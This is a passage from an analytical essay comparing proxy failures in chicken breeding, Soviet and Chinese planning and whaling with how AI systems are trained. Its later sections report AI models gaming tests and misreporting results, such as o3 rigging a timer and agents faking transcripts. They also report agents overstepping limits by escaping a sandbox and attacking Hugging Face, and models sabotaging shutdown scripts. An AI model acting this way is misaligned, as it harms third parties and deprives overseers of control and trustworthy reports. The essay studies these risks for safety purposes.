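John and colleagues argue more generally that a proxy can't drift far from the goal if something also selects or disciplines the *regulator*, their term for whoever uses the proxy to reward or select others. A company that pays bonuses for the wrong thing loses money, and if it doesn't change, it may go bankrupt. John and colleagues think failure can be "persistent and far-reaching" where regulators face few constraints, as in some public institutions.

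They also acknowledge that markets do this only for harms that cost the company money. Pollution, for example, doesn't cost the polluter anything unless somebody taxes it. Similarly, the threat of bankruptcy might make an egg producer reduce hen deaths, but it would not make the producer give hens more room.

Suppose a practice earns its owner 30 and does harm worth 100. An owner who bears a tenth of the harm loses 10 and carries on, while one who bears half loses 50 and stops. On this view, laws, fines and boycotts work by raising the owner's share of the harm, even though the practice is as harmful as before.

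The table compares the cases. The times are rough and run from the point at which the people in charge could have known.

| Harm | Who bore most of it | What reduced or ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat farming in Hanoi | The government paying for the tails | Officials ended the bounty | Almost immediate once discovered |
| Crops lost after the sparrow campaign | Villagers and the state | Mao ended the campaign | About two years |
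| Excess grain procurement in China | Villagers, then the cities | The state took less grain | About a year and a half |
| Falling fertility in American cows | Farmers | New indexes and breeding methods | Decades |
| Poor second crops of spruce | Forest owners | Mixed planting, storms and beetles | About a century |
| Fast growth in Dutch supermarket chicken | Birds | Public shaming of retailers | A few years |
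| Bare cages in the EU | Hens | Campaigns, then a ban | 47 years |
| Illegal Soviet whaling | Whales, then the industry | Observers and depletion | More than 20 years |
| Hunger of broilers' parents | Birds | Nothing so far | No correction |

The hypothesis fits the cases of rats, sparrows, cages and hungry birds reasonably well. It also fits Muir's experiment, which is especially useful to compare with the cages because both involve the same kind of animal in the same kind of housing. Deaths in cages cost producers money, and a geneticist could largely eliminate them within a few generations. Confinement didn't cost producers money, and politicians took almost half a century to restrict it.

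Dairy cows and spruce are exceptions, because correction was slow even though the harm fell on the owners. The harm was gradual in both cases, and harm that takes 80 years to reach an owner does little to deter them.

Dutch chicken is the opposite exception. The birds bore the harm, but supermarkets changed within a few years, probably because Wakker Dier's campaign put pressure on all the chains at once. A reformer who acts alone can fail, as in John and colleagues' example of Princeton University, which tried to stop inflating grades but eventually gave up because no other university followed and students ranked Princeton lower.

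It is harder to tell whether China fits the hypothesis. Villagers bore nearly all the harm and had no powerful outside advocate, so the hypothesis predicts no correction, but one came about a year and a half after Mao's first clear warning. If the shortage in the cities was decisive, the case fits. However, the disaster was also so large that even an indifferent government might eventually have responded.

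Correction seems to depend on who bears the losses, how soon they bear them, and whether they can see the cause. But nine cases are too few to separate these three explanations, and some of the dates rest on a judgment about when somebody "could have known".

### When the correction becomes a target

The usual way to correct an objective is to add another measure, such as fertility or leg health, which is also a proxy.

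Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, argue that proxy failure occurred in the study of animal welfare. The field began in the late 1970s, and its researchers wanted it to be taken seriously as a science. Talk of animals' feelings seemed unscientific, so they relied on indicators they could measure objectively, such as heart rate and stress hormones. Scientists, companies and policymakers then concentrated on lowering these numbers. Browning and Veit say this is partly why researchers overlooked animals' positive experiences for so long.

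They don't describe any animals that became worse off because somebody lowered their stress hormones. Their example therefore shows that focusing on one welfare measure can distract people from the rest of welfare, which is a milder problem than a full proxy failure. The legs of broiler chickens are a more worrying example, because breeders steadily reduced deformities while the birds on farms kept limping.

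John and colleagues expect new measures to set off what they call a *proxy treadmill*:

1. Those under selection find a cheaper way to score well.
2. The regulator demands a higher score or adds another measure.
3. They find a way around that too.

Their example is pregnancy in primates. Mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, and mothers evolved to require more of it, so embryos now make very large amounts.

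Browning and Veit are more optimistic. They think a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could become stable, because together they would be closely tied to what people care about. Chicken breeding partly supports this view, because chickens, unlike rat-catchers, can't fake what is being measured, such as the straightness of their legs. But measures that can't be faked still need maintenance. When Aviagen bought a more accurate X-ray device in 2007, the recorded rate of dyschondroplasia went up, so the old device had probably been missing cases. Leg burns from dirty litter later became so rare on the breeding farms that staff could no longer select against them effectively. Aviagen responded by adding fewer fresh wood shavings when topping up the litter, so that more birds would develop burns.

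Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, takes a middle position in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He thinks combining measures is almost always useful, but that each one takes time and money. His father saw the number of hospital administrators grow until doctors had less time for patients.

Another option is to make less depend on the measure. John and colleagues report that economists have repeatedly concluded from their models that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward for it should be. This helps explain why so many firms pay a fixed wage. China's cuts in procurement worked similarly. The forecasts were still unreliable, but the state demanded less, so a bad forecast was less likely to starve a village.

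### What never came back

China's correction came in 1960, after tens of millions of people had died. German villagers never regained most of their rights to graze animals and gather wood, though few people depended on those rights by the time foresters returned to mixed planting.

Some whales, including many humpback populations, have recovered well. Antarctic blue whales are still at a few percent of their original numbers, and only about 30 right whales remain in the eastern North Pacific.

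In farm animals, the losses are partly genetic. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe how inherited defects spread through dairy herds because breeders used a few outstanding bulls too heavily. Breeders can now find many of these defects with DNA tests and breed them out, but they can't recover gene variants that have disappeared altogether. This makes the old unselected flocks and herds valuable, because they preserve some of the variants that commercial lines have lost.

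Broilers live only a few weeks, so slow correction also comes too late for many of the birds harmed. Britain slaughtered roughly 800 million broilers a year in the 2000s. If a quarter of them walked badly, that was about 200 million lame birds a year, or more than three billion over the 16 years between the two British surveys. Even a complete cure for lameness in 2008 would not have helped any of those birds.

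## Do today's AI systems fail in the same way, and can they be corrected in the same way?

Developers train AI systems by a process that resembles selective breeding. The system produces many outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, just as breeders don't design a chicken's legs. The scoring is therefore the objective, and developers mostly score outputs with either a model that predicts what people would prefer or an automatic test.

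### Standing in for human judgement

People can't grade the enormous number of answers that training produces, so developers build a *reward model* to do it:

1. An AI system writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second model to predict them.
3. This second model, the reward model, can then score any new answer.
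4. Developers train the AI system to write answers that score highly.

The score is a proxy for people's judgement, which is itself only a proxy for whether an answer is good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or *gold*, reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

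One of their methods, *best-of-n*, has the system write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means harder optimisation. The gold score *R* followed this curve:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, and an average ordinary answer scores 0.

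| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Gold score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |
| About 24 million | 0 |

The gain from choosing among 60,000 answers is about a third smaller than the gain from choosing among 100. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the more common way to train against a reward model, produced a curve that also rises and then falls, with a slightly different formula.

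The gold score would have kept rising if the proxy's only fault had been independent bell-curve noise. It fell, so the proxy had a worse fault. This supports conclusion A, that hard optimisation damages what the objective omits, more directly than any evidence from farm animals does, although the experiment measured the damage with another model's scores instead of people's judgements.

One result counts against a simple version of premise 6, that a more powerful system pushes harder. When Gao and colleagues optimised systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the larger system gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Both systems were tiny by 2026 standards, though, and neither could interfere with the scoring.

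Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. These methods tend to produce long answers, and penalising length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the rise and fall as established and examines how far developers should optimise, given how many human comparisons they have.

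### Cheating on the test

For programming and similar tasks, developers can often use an automatic test instead of a reward model. But a system that can access the computer running the test can sometimes tamper with the test. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the task it was meant to measure.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes many examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote looked up the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and disabled a function the timer relied on, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

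On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On a second set it cheated more than 43 times as often, perhaps because it could read the entire scoring function. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program was what the user intended, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. In another test, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way, though people occasionally cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late.

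An honest programmer given the same target would have written a fast program, so this is gaming, like the rat farming in Hanoi. Over-optimising a reward model is usually more like breeding broilers, because flattering answers really do please people.

Cheating may also be an especially damaging kind of error. Most models of Goodhart's law assume that a measure's errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is least achieved, and optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero. The goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, so we can't predict the damage from their frequency alone. A program that rewrites its own test fits the example fairly well, because it gets a perfect score while doing none of the work.

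AI training combines selection with the ability to cheat, which were separate in the historical cases. The chickens were shaped by selection but couldn't cheat. Chinese officials could, but their motive didn't come from the quotas, because they already wanted to keep their posts. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so it had probably learned to cheat from earlier training. If so, selection produced the cheating, which is some evidence for conclusion C, that training will instil aims the makers don't want.

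Cheating on programming tests is weak evidence about AI misalignment if it is just a narrow habit. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether the cheating spreads to other behavior. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in unrelated tests. It cooperated with people who said they had malicious plans, and it reasoned privately about hiding its goals. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12 percent of runs.

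Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation but not in longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Apparently much of that misbehaviour came from learning to do something forbidden.

The study is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work.

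### A system that can model its overseers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off internet access and intended most of the *agents* (running copies of a model that can use tools and take actions) to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff from METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

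Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours they worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. But they had also read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how codes were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

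This can't happen in a breeding programme, because a hen's body reflects the scores that her ancestors actually received. These agents acted on a mistaken prediction of what the scorer would reward. A developer can therefore get behaviour that the current test doesn't reward, just because the system predicts that the behaviour will be rewarded.

The agents' training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI found that during one earlier training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. One agent received a high reward after exploiting an unknown flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI plainly didn't want this, so rewarding it was a specification error, which gives conclusion B some support.

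The agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found faked outputs in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small tests of the method. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but people rely on the same transcripts to find out what went wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that an agent in separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute did try to trick a person into running malicious code.

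### Who is left out

In the July test, the scorer checked for a correct code, and no amount of damage to Hugging Face or any other company would have lowered the score.

The theorem that ignored features end up at their lowest possible value doesn't apply directly to reward models. Neth notes that a proxy can include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, or can track something merely correlated with the goal. A reward model takes the whole answer as input and starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may give some weight to animals or strangers without anyone having planned it.

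Researchers can measure part of this. Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench (2025) from 1,850 questions based on the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 that pair 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios. AI models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The results differed significantly between leading models and between kinds of animal.

So animals' interests seem to count for more in some systems than in others, and developers can probably change how much they count. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the interests of non-human beings in the constitution it published in January 2026. This gives animals a kind of representation, through people with power over the objective. But AnimalHarmBench measures what models write, and a system that gives considerate answers about hens could still ration their feed if it managed a farm for an owner who wanted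 cheap eggs.

### Fast corrections

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with users went well. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the release was complete.

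This was one of the fastest corrections in these cases, which fits the hypothesis that people correct a failure quickly when it harms whoever set the objective. Software is also easier to correct. OpenAI still had an exact copy of the previous model, whereas a poultry breeder's decision takes about four years to affect commercial flocks.

Milder flattery that users enjoy harms the company much less, so the hypothesis predicts that the company will correct it more slowly. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they claim that the chatbot encourages paranoia and feigns compassion. No court has ruled on those claims.

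After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and held back its largest planned training run. It delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. These were strong responses compared with that of poultry breeders, who kept selecting for growth throughout their work on leg health.

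Much of the work during the pauses went into containment, such as better isolation and monitoring. Like trimming hens' beaks, this is closer to a workaround than a correction, but it can still help a lot. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

A full correction would change what training rewards. OpenAI says it is also doing this by rewarding agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. But METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model for cheating that a monitor catches also trains it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggested fixing the flaw in the scoring instead.

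Corrections can also have side effects. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

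### Harm that reached outsiders first

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack before it began. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios, a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

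An effective response came about eight weeks after the first sighting, compared with decades for broilers. But lameness in broilers built up over many generations, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. If a failure can be over in days, a correction that takes weeks can only help with later ones.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, also gives a more general warning that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

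The July attack was not an isolated case. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

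METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, had much better information than the International Whaling Commission, which had only false catch reports. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI decided which dates they would examine. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

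### Commercial pressure

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI knowingly made that trade-off. The company denies neglecting the problem, and its spokesman said every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

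Even if OpenAI's defence is true, it isn't very reassuring, because a company that stops to fix a problem all its competitors share may fall behind them. Dutch supermarkets feared this until campaigners pressured all of them at once. A group of American non-profits has tried something similar through the courts. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together, asking for a halt to further AI development.

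The American government seems unlikely to impose such a halt. Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele* reports that President Trump thinks fears about AI are exaggerated and has said the country won't slow down.

Customers may have more effect. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks restricting what their agents can access and how long they can run. One source said the Hugging Face attack had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. The agents in that attack had also taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Agents that break into computers are therefore expensive for AI companies, which gives those companies a selfish reason to correct them. Developers have less of a selfish reason to correct a system that treats animals badly on its owner's behalf, because it costs them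 almost nothing.

### Do models resist being switched off?

People can stop any of these failures by switching the system off, unless the system prevents them. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. In an early version of the test, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. In later tests of more models, one interfered in up to 97 percent of runs, depending on the instructions.

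Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous because they told the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied that some models still interfered under clearer instructions, but agreed that the wording made a large difference. Strangely, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown if it was in the *system prompt*, where developers put their standing instructions.

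*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* ran an adaptation of Palisade's shutdown test, a more realistic version of it, and two tests of cheating. In all four, o3 misbehaved by far the most, often despite instructions not to. The same model did worst on both kinds of test, which fits the view that resistance to shutdown comes from training that rewards finishing the task above almost everything else. The tests don't show that models value their own survival. But a model that removes obstacles to finishing its task may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle, whatever the reason, and the agents in the July attack were unusually persistent.

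### When people no longer do the work

In the planning cases, the people who carried out the plan could also get in its way. They could do this in three ways:

- **Starving.** Hungry peasants can't farm properly, so taking too much grain reduces later harvests, and by 1960 the shortage had reached Beijing.
- **Refusing.** Hanoi's sewer workers went on strike, and Chinese villagers hid grain.
- **Leaking.** Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about the torture of farmers in his district. Soviet whaling scientists kept records of the true catch, which eventually became public.

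None of these worked quickly enough to prevent the damage, but they made a harmful plan harder to carry out and keep secret.

AI agents don't go hungry, and if one stops work, a company can replace it with another copy. But agents can refuse. OpenAI describes agents that read the message board, judged the attack to be unethical and declined to join. Another agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted a message telling it to. About 700 others took part, so the refusals didn't stop the attack. OpenAI discovered the attack through a security alert.

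Whether an agent refuses also depends on how its developer trained it. A government that wanted obedient officials had to find or intimidate thousands of them individually, whereas a developer can train one obedient model and copy it. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful orders, and every copy will then have the same disposition, unlike officials in a civil service.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this further, arguing that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some influence even where nobody asks their opinion. If AI systems take over the work, institutions can neglect people with much less harm to themselves. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and have little need to tax their citizens.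 Voting may not make up for this loss of influence, because whoever controls the economy can also influence politics and culture.

In this argument, people could lose out even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. They could lose the same kind of protection that male turkeys lost when breeders switched to artificial insemination.

People whose labour isn't needed aren't always neglected, though. Norway has a great deal of oil money and still treats its citizens well, and many democracies spend heavily on retired people. In both cases, people had political power before institutions stopped needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues' concern is therefore more serious for people with little political power, and for everyone if political power depends on economic usefulness more than it seems to.

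One advantage of AI systems over human officials is that they often leave a written record of their reasoning, whereas no government could read its officials' thoughts. OpenAI's monitoring of that reasoning wasn't running during the July test, but the company estimates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, the record belongs to the company that runs the system. It can help a company that wants to find a mistake, but if the company has knowingly accepted a harm, the people affected may need an insider to leak the record.

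## How much should these cases change anyone's mind about AI?

The attack on Hugging Face already showed that an AI system can do damage while pursuing a high score, so the older cases about chickens and grain quotas aren't needed to establish that. They may still add some evidence, but how much depends partly on how people chose them.

### Targets that worked

Writers looking for proxy failures have little reason to mention targets that worked as people hoped. But breeding for yield and campaigning to meet a numerical target also produced two of the twentieth century's great successes.

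Starting in the 1940s, Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico bred wheat for high yield and resistance to rust, a fungal disease. They later crossed it with short varieties, because well-fertilised tall wheat grows heavy heads and falls over. India imported the new seed in the 1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. People call the spread of such wheat and rice the Green Revolution.

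The Green Revolution in India did harm that the yield figures didn't measure. Farmers in Punjab pumped groundwater faster than rain replaced it, fertiliser polluted rivers, and many local varieties went out of use. So conclusion A, that hard optimisation damages what the objective omits, holds here too. But few people think India would have been better off without the extra wheat, so A can be true even of a policy that did far more good than harm.

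The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, when 10 to 15 million people a year were catching the disease. The early plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in affected countries, but the number of vaccinations became a poor proxy for progress. Indian vaccinators reported huge totals, partly by revaccinating people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, and outbreaks continued. The campaign then concentrated on finding every case and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

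The smallpox campaign paid a bounty, as Hanoi had, to people who reported cases. But its staff checked the reports, and they were measuring the disease itself. The campaign also had victims, because some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

Soviet planning also had successes. *Economic Strategies in the “Khrushchev Decade”* (2024) describes rising food consumption per person in the 1950s and rapid economic growth, and places the Soviet Union among the world leaders in atomic energy and rockets.

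### Seabright's criticism of Scott

The economist Paul Seabright complained about this kind of selection when he reviewed *Seeing Like a State* for the London Review of Books in 1999. He begins with a wealthy couple who knew nothing about making wine but bought a vineyard in Languedoc, followed the advice of two professors, and produced wine that critics compared with the best of Bordeaux. Seabright says that nobody who hears the start of this story expects it to end well. He thinks people like stories in which textbook knowledge fails, and that Scott has this bias without realising it.

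Seabright also thinks Scott uses "fail" ambiguously. The word could mean that a scheme delivered less than its keenest supporters hoped, which is true of almost every scheme, or that the world would have been better off without it. Scott discusses Soviet collectivisation and scientific agriculture as though they shared central flaws, but scientific agriculture has helped feed an enormous number of people. On German forestry, Seabright finds Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether the country would have done better without it.

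Seabright's vineyard example is also hand-picked, and he admits that Scott sometimes acknowledges the achievements of the schemes he attacks. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, was more favourable and praised Scott's book as a well-argued account of the damage done by centrally planned social engineering. That description is fair, but we can't estimate how often planning does damage from an account of the damage alone.

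### The Soviet nail factory

The story of the Soviet factory that made tiny shoes is also told about nails. In that version, the factory makes tiny nails to meet a quota set by number, then enormous ones when planners switch to a quota set by weight.

Newsweek printed the nail factory story as fact in 1957 and placed the factory in Kuibyshev. But the Soviet satirical magazine Krokodil had already run a cartoon, apparently in 1954, of a manager showing off a single giant nail hanging from a crane. Newsweek may have been reporting on a real factory or repeating a joke. The story as people usually tell it remains unconfirmed.

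The giant nail story isn't true, but less colourful examples of the incentive it illustrates have better support. In 1959 Khrushchev complained in Pravda that factories made chandeliers too heavy because the plan measured them in tons, and sofas too large because it measured them in roubles. The economic historian Alec Nove describes sheet steel that was too thick because it was also measured in tons. Meyer Kron's memoir describes a shoe factory that labelled cut, unassembled leather as finished pairs.

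*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) gives a better idea of how common it was for Soviet managers to report goods that didn't exist. It uses court and party records from archives that had once been closed. Earlier researchers had depended on emigrants' memories and on Soviet newspapers, where censors allowed such stories only if they suited official policy. The courts punished some managers harshly. After a secret decree in 1946, they convicted 242 of 249 defendants within four months and sentenced four to death. But Harrison concludes that undetected false accounting was pervasive and mostly low-level, because everyone tolerated small errors and large ones were dangerous.

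Harrison's evidence suggests that an ordinary Soviet target led to many small lies and a fair amount of real output. Someone who knows only the nail story would expect a bad target to produce absurd results instead.

### Dantzig's diet

Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) warns that AI will make measurable goals much easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. Society may then keep optimising the measurable goals long after they stop matching what people want. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a LessWrong post by Grue_Slinky, objects that people usually notice when this happens and stop, and uses a diet as its main example.

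George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for finding the quantities that maximise or minimise a weighted sum within set limits. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that his doctor advised him in the early 1950s to lose weight. He decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his diet from over 500 foods, with a limit of fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to feel as full as possible, so he told the computer to maximise the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

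1. The first menu looked odd but possible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so he removed it.
2. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes.
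3. The third menu included two pounds of bran. His wife, Anne, doubted he would make it to the hospital, so he limited the bran as well.
4. The fourth replaced the bran with two pounds of molasses.

Anne then took over, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

The story gives the critique limited support. Dantzig found each mistake within about a day, and the worst harm was a mouthful of brine. But quick correction was likely because he had set the objective and was going to eat the result himself. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought it was crazy for Dantzig to follow his own diet plan, because they normally worked out "schedules of activities for others to follow, not for ourselves". By contrast, the parents of broiler chickens are fed on a schedule that somebody else worked out, and nobody has corrected it.

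The mistakes were also absurd enough to notice. Both Dantzigs might have missed a menu that was slightly short of one vitamin. And the limits didn't fix the objective, which still scored more food as better, no matter how much was already on the menu. When Dantzig limited one food, the computer switched to the next-best one.

One commenter on the post argued that Christiano's scenario is about a world in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps over 90 percent, which has no real precedent. Another pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations that people could ignore, whereas newer systems can act before anyone realises what they are doing. OpenAI's agents acted this way in July 2026.

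The second commenter also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that social media systems trained to maximise clicks push people towards extreme views, because extremists are more predictable. If he is right, people failed to drop a harmful target used worldwide. But his claim is disputed, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reportedly said that Facebook had already changed its system.

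The critique's second objection was that nobody could yet see the problem happening in AI at the end of the 2010s. This was reasonable then, but evidence from deployed systems and agents has since made it outdated.

### Working out the update

Suppose someone thinks a conclusion about AI is 25 percent likely before hearing about any of the cases. This is the same as odds of 1 to 3. If the cases have a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds double to 2 to 3, or 40 percent. (These probabilities, and the others in this part, are invented.)

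A ratio of 2 is probably too high for a collection of famous disasters. Suppose people have pursued 10,000 targets hard. If 30 percent of those efforts caused serious harm, a writer has 3,000 disasters to choose from. If only 1 percent did, the writer still has 100, which is more than enough to find a dozen examples.

The size of the update therefore depends on how likely it is that such cases would be on record if the conclusion were true, compared with if it were false. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and the person who started at 25 percent should move only to about 27 percent.

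Controlled comparisons avoid much of this problem. The Minnesota researchers set aside their unselected Holsteins decades before they knew how selection would affect fertility. If selection had done no harm, they would have found that too. One comparison like this is better evidence than several anecdotes about officials' mistakes.

The Soviet and Chinese cases also overlap. China based its first five-year plan, which began in 1953, on the Soviet model and had Soviet advisers. Both governments collectivised farms, took grain to pay for industry, and judged officials by targets. During the Great Leap, Chinese officials made peasants plant crops much too close together, partly because of the theories of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko. If something peculiar to communist rule caused the Soviet famine, it could easily have caused the Chinese one too. The overlap isn't complete, because Mao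 also meant the Leap as a departure from the Soviet model.

Suppose each of four cases has a ratio of 2. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which takes 25 percent to 84 percent. If all four are really the same case, the ratio is still 2, and the answer is 40 percent. For cases that partly overlap, the ratio for the second has to take the first into account:

P(Chinese famine | Soviet famine, conclusion true) ÷ P(Chinese famine | Soviet famine, conclusion false)

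If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the Chinese famine multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.2. The combined ratio for the two famines is then 2.4, which gives a probability of 44 percent.

The farming cases also overlap, because breeders of chickens, turkeys and cows all used the same theory of selection. But farming and planning have little in common, so a mechanism that appears in both is less likely to be specific to either field.

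The three conclusions need separate updates, because the same record can be good evidence for one and useless for another.

| Conclusion | Probability of the record if true | Probability if false | Ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hard optimisation damages what the objective omits | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 50% |
| B: the makers will fail to notice what they omitted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 30% |
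| C: the system will come to pursue aims its makers don't want | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 25% |

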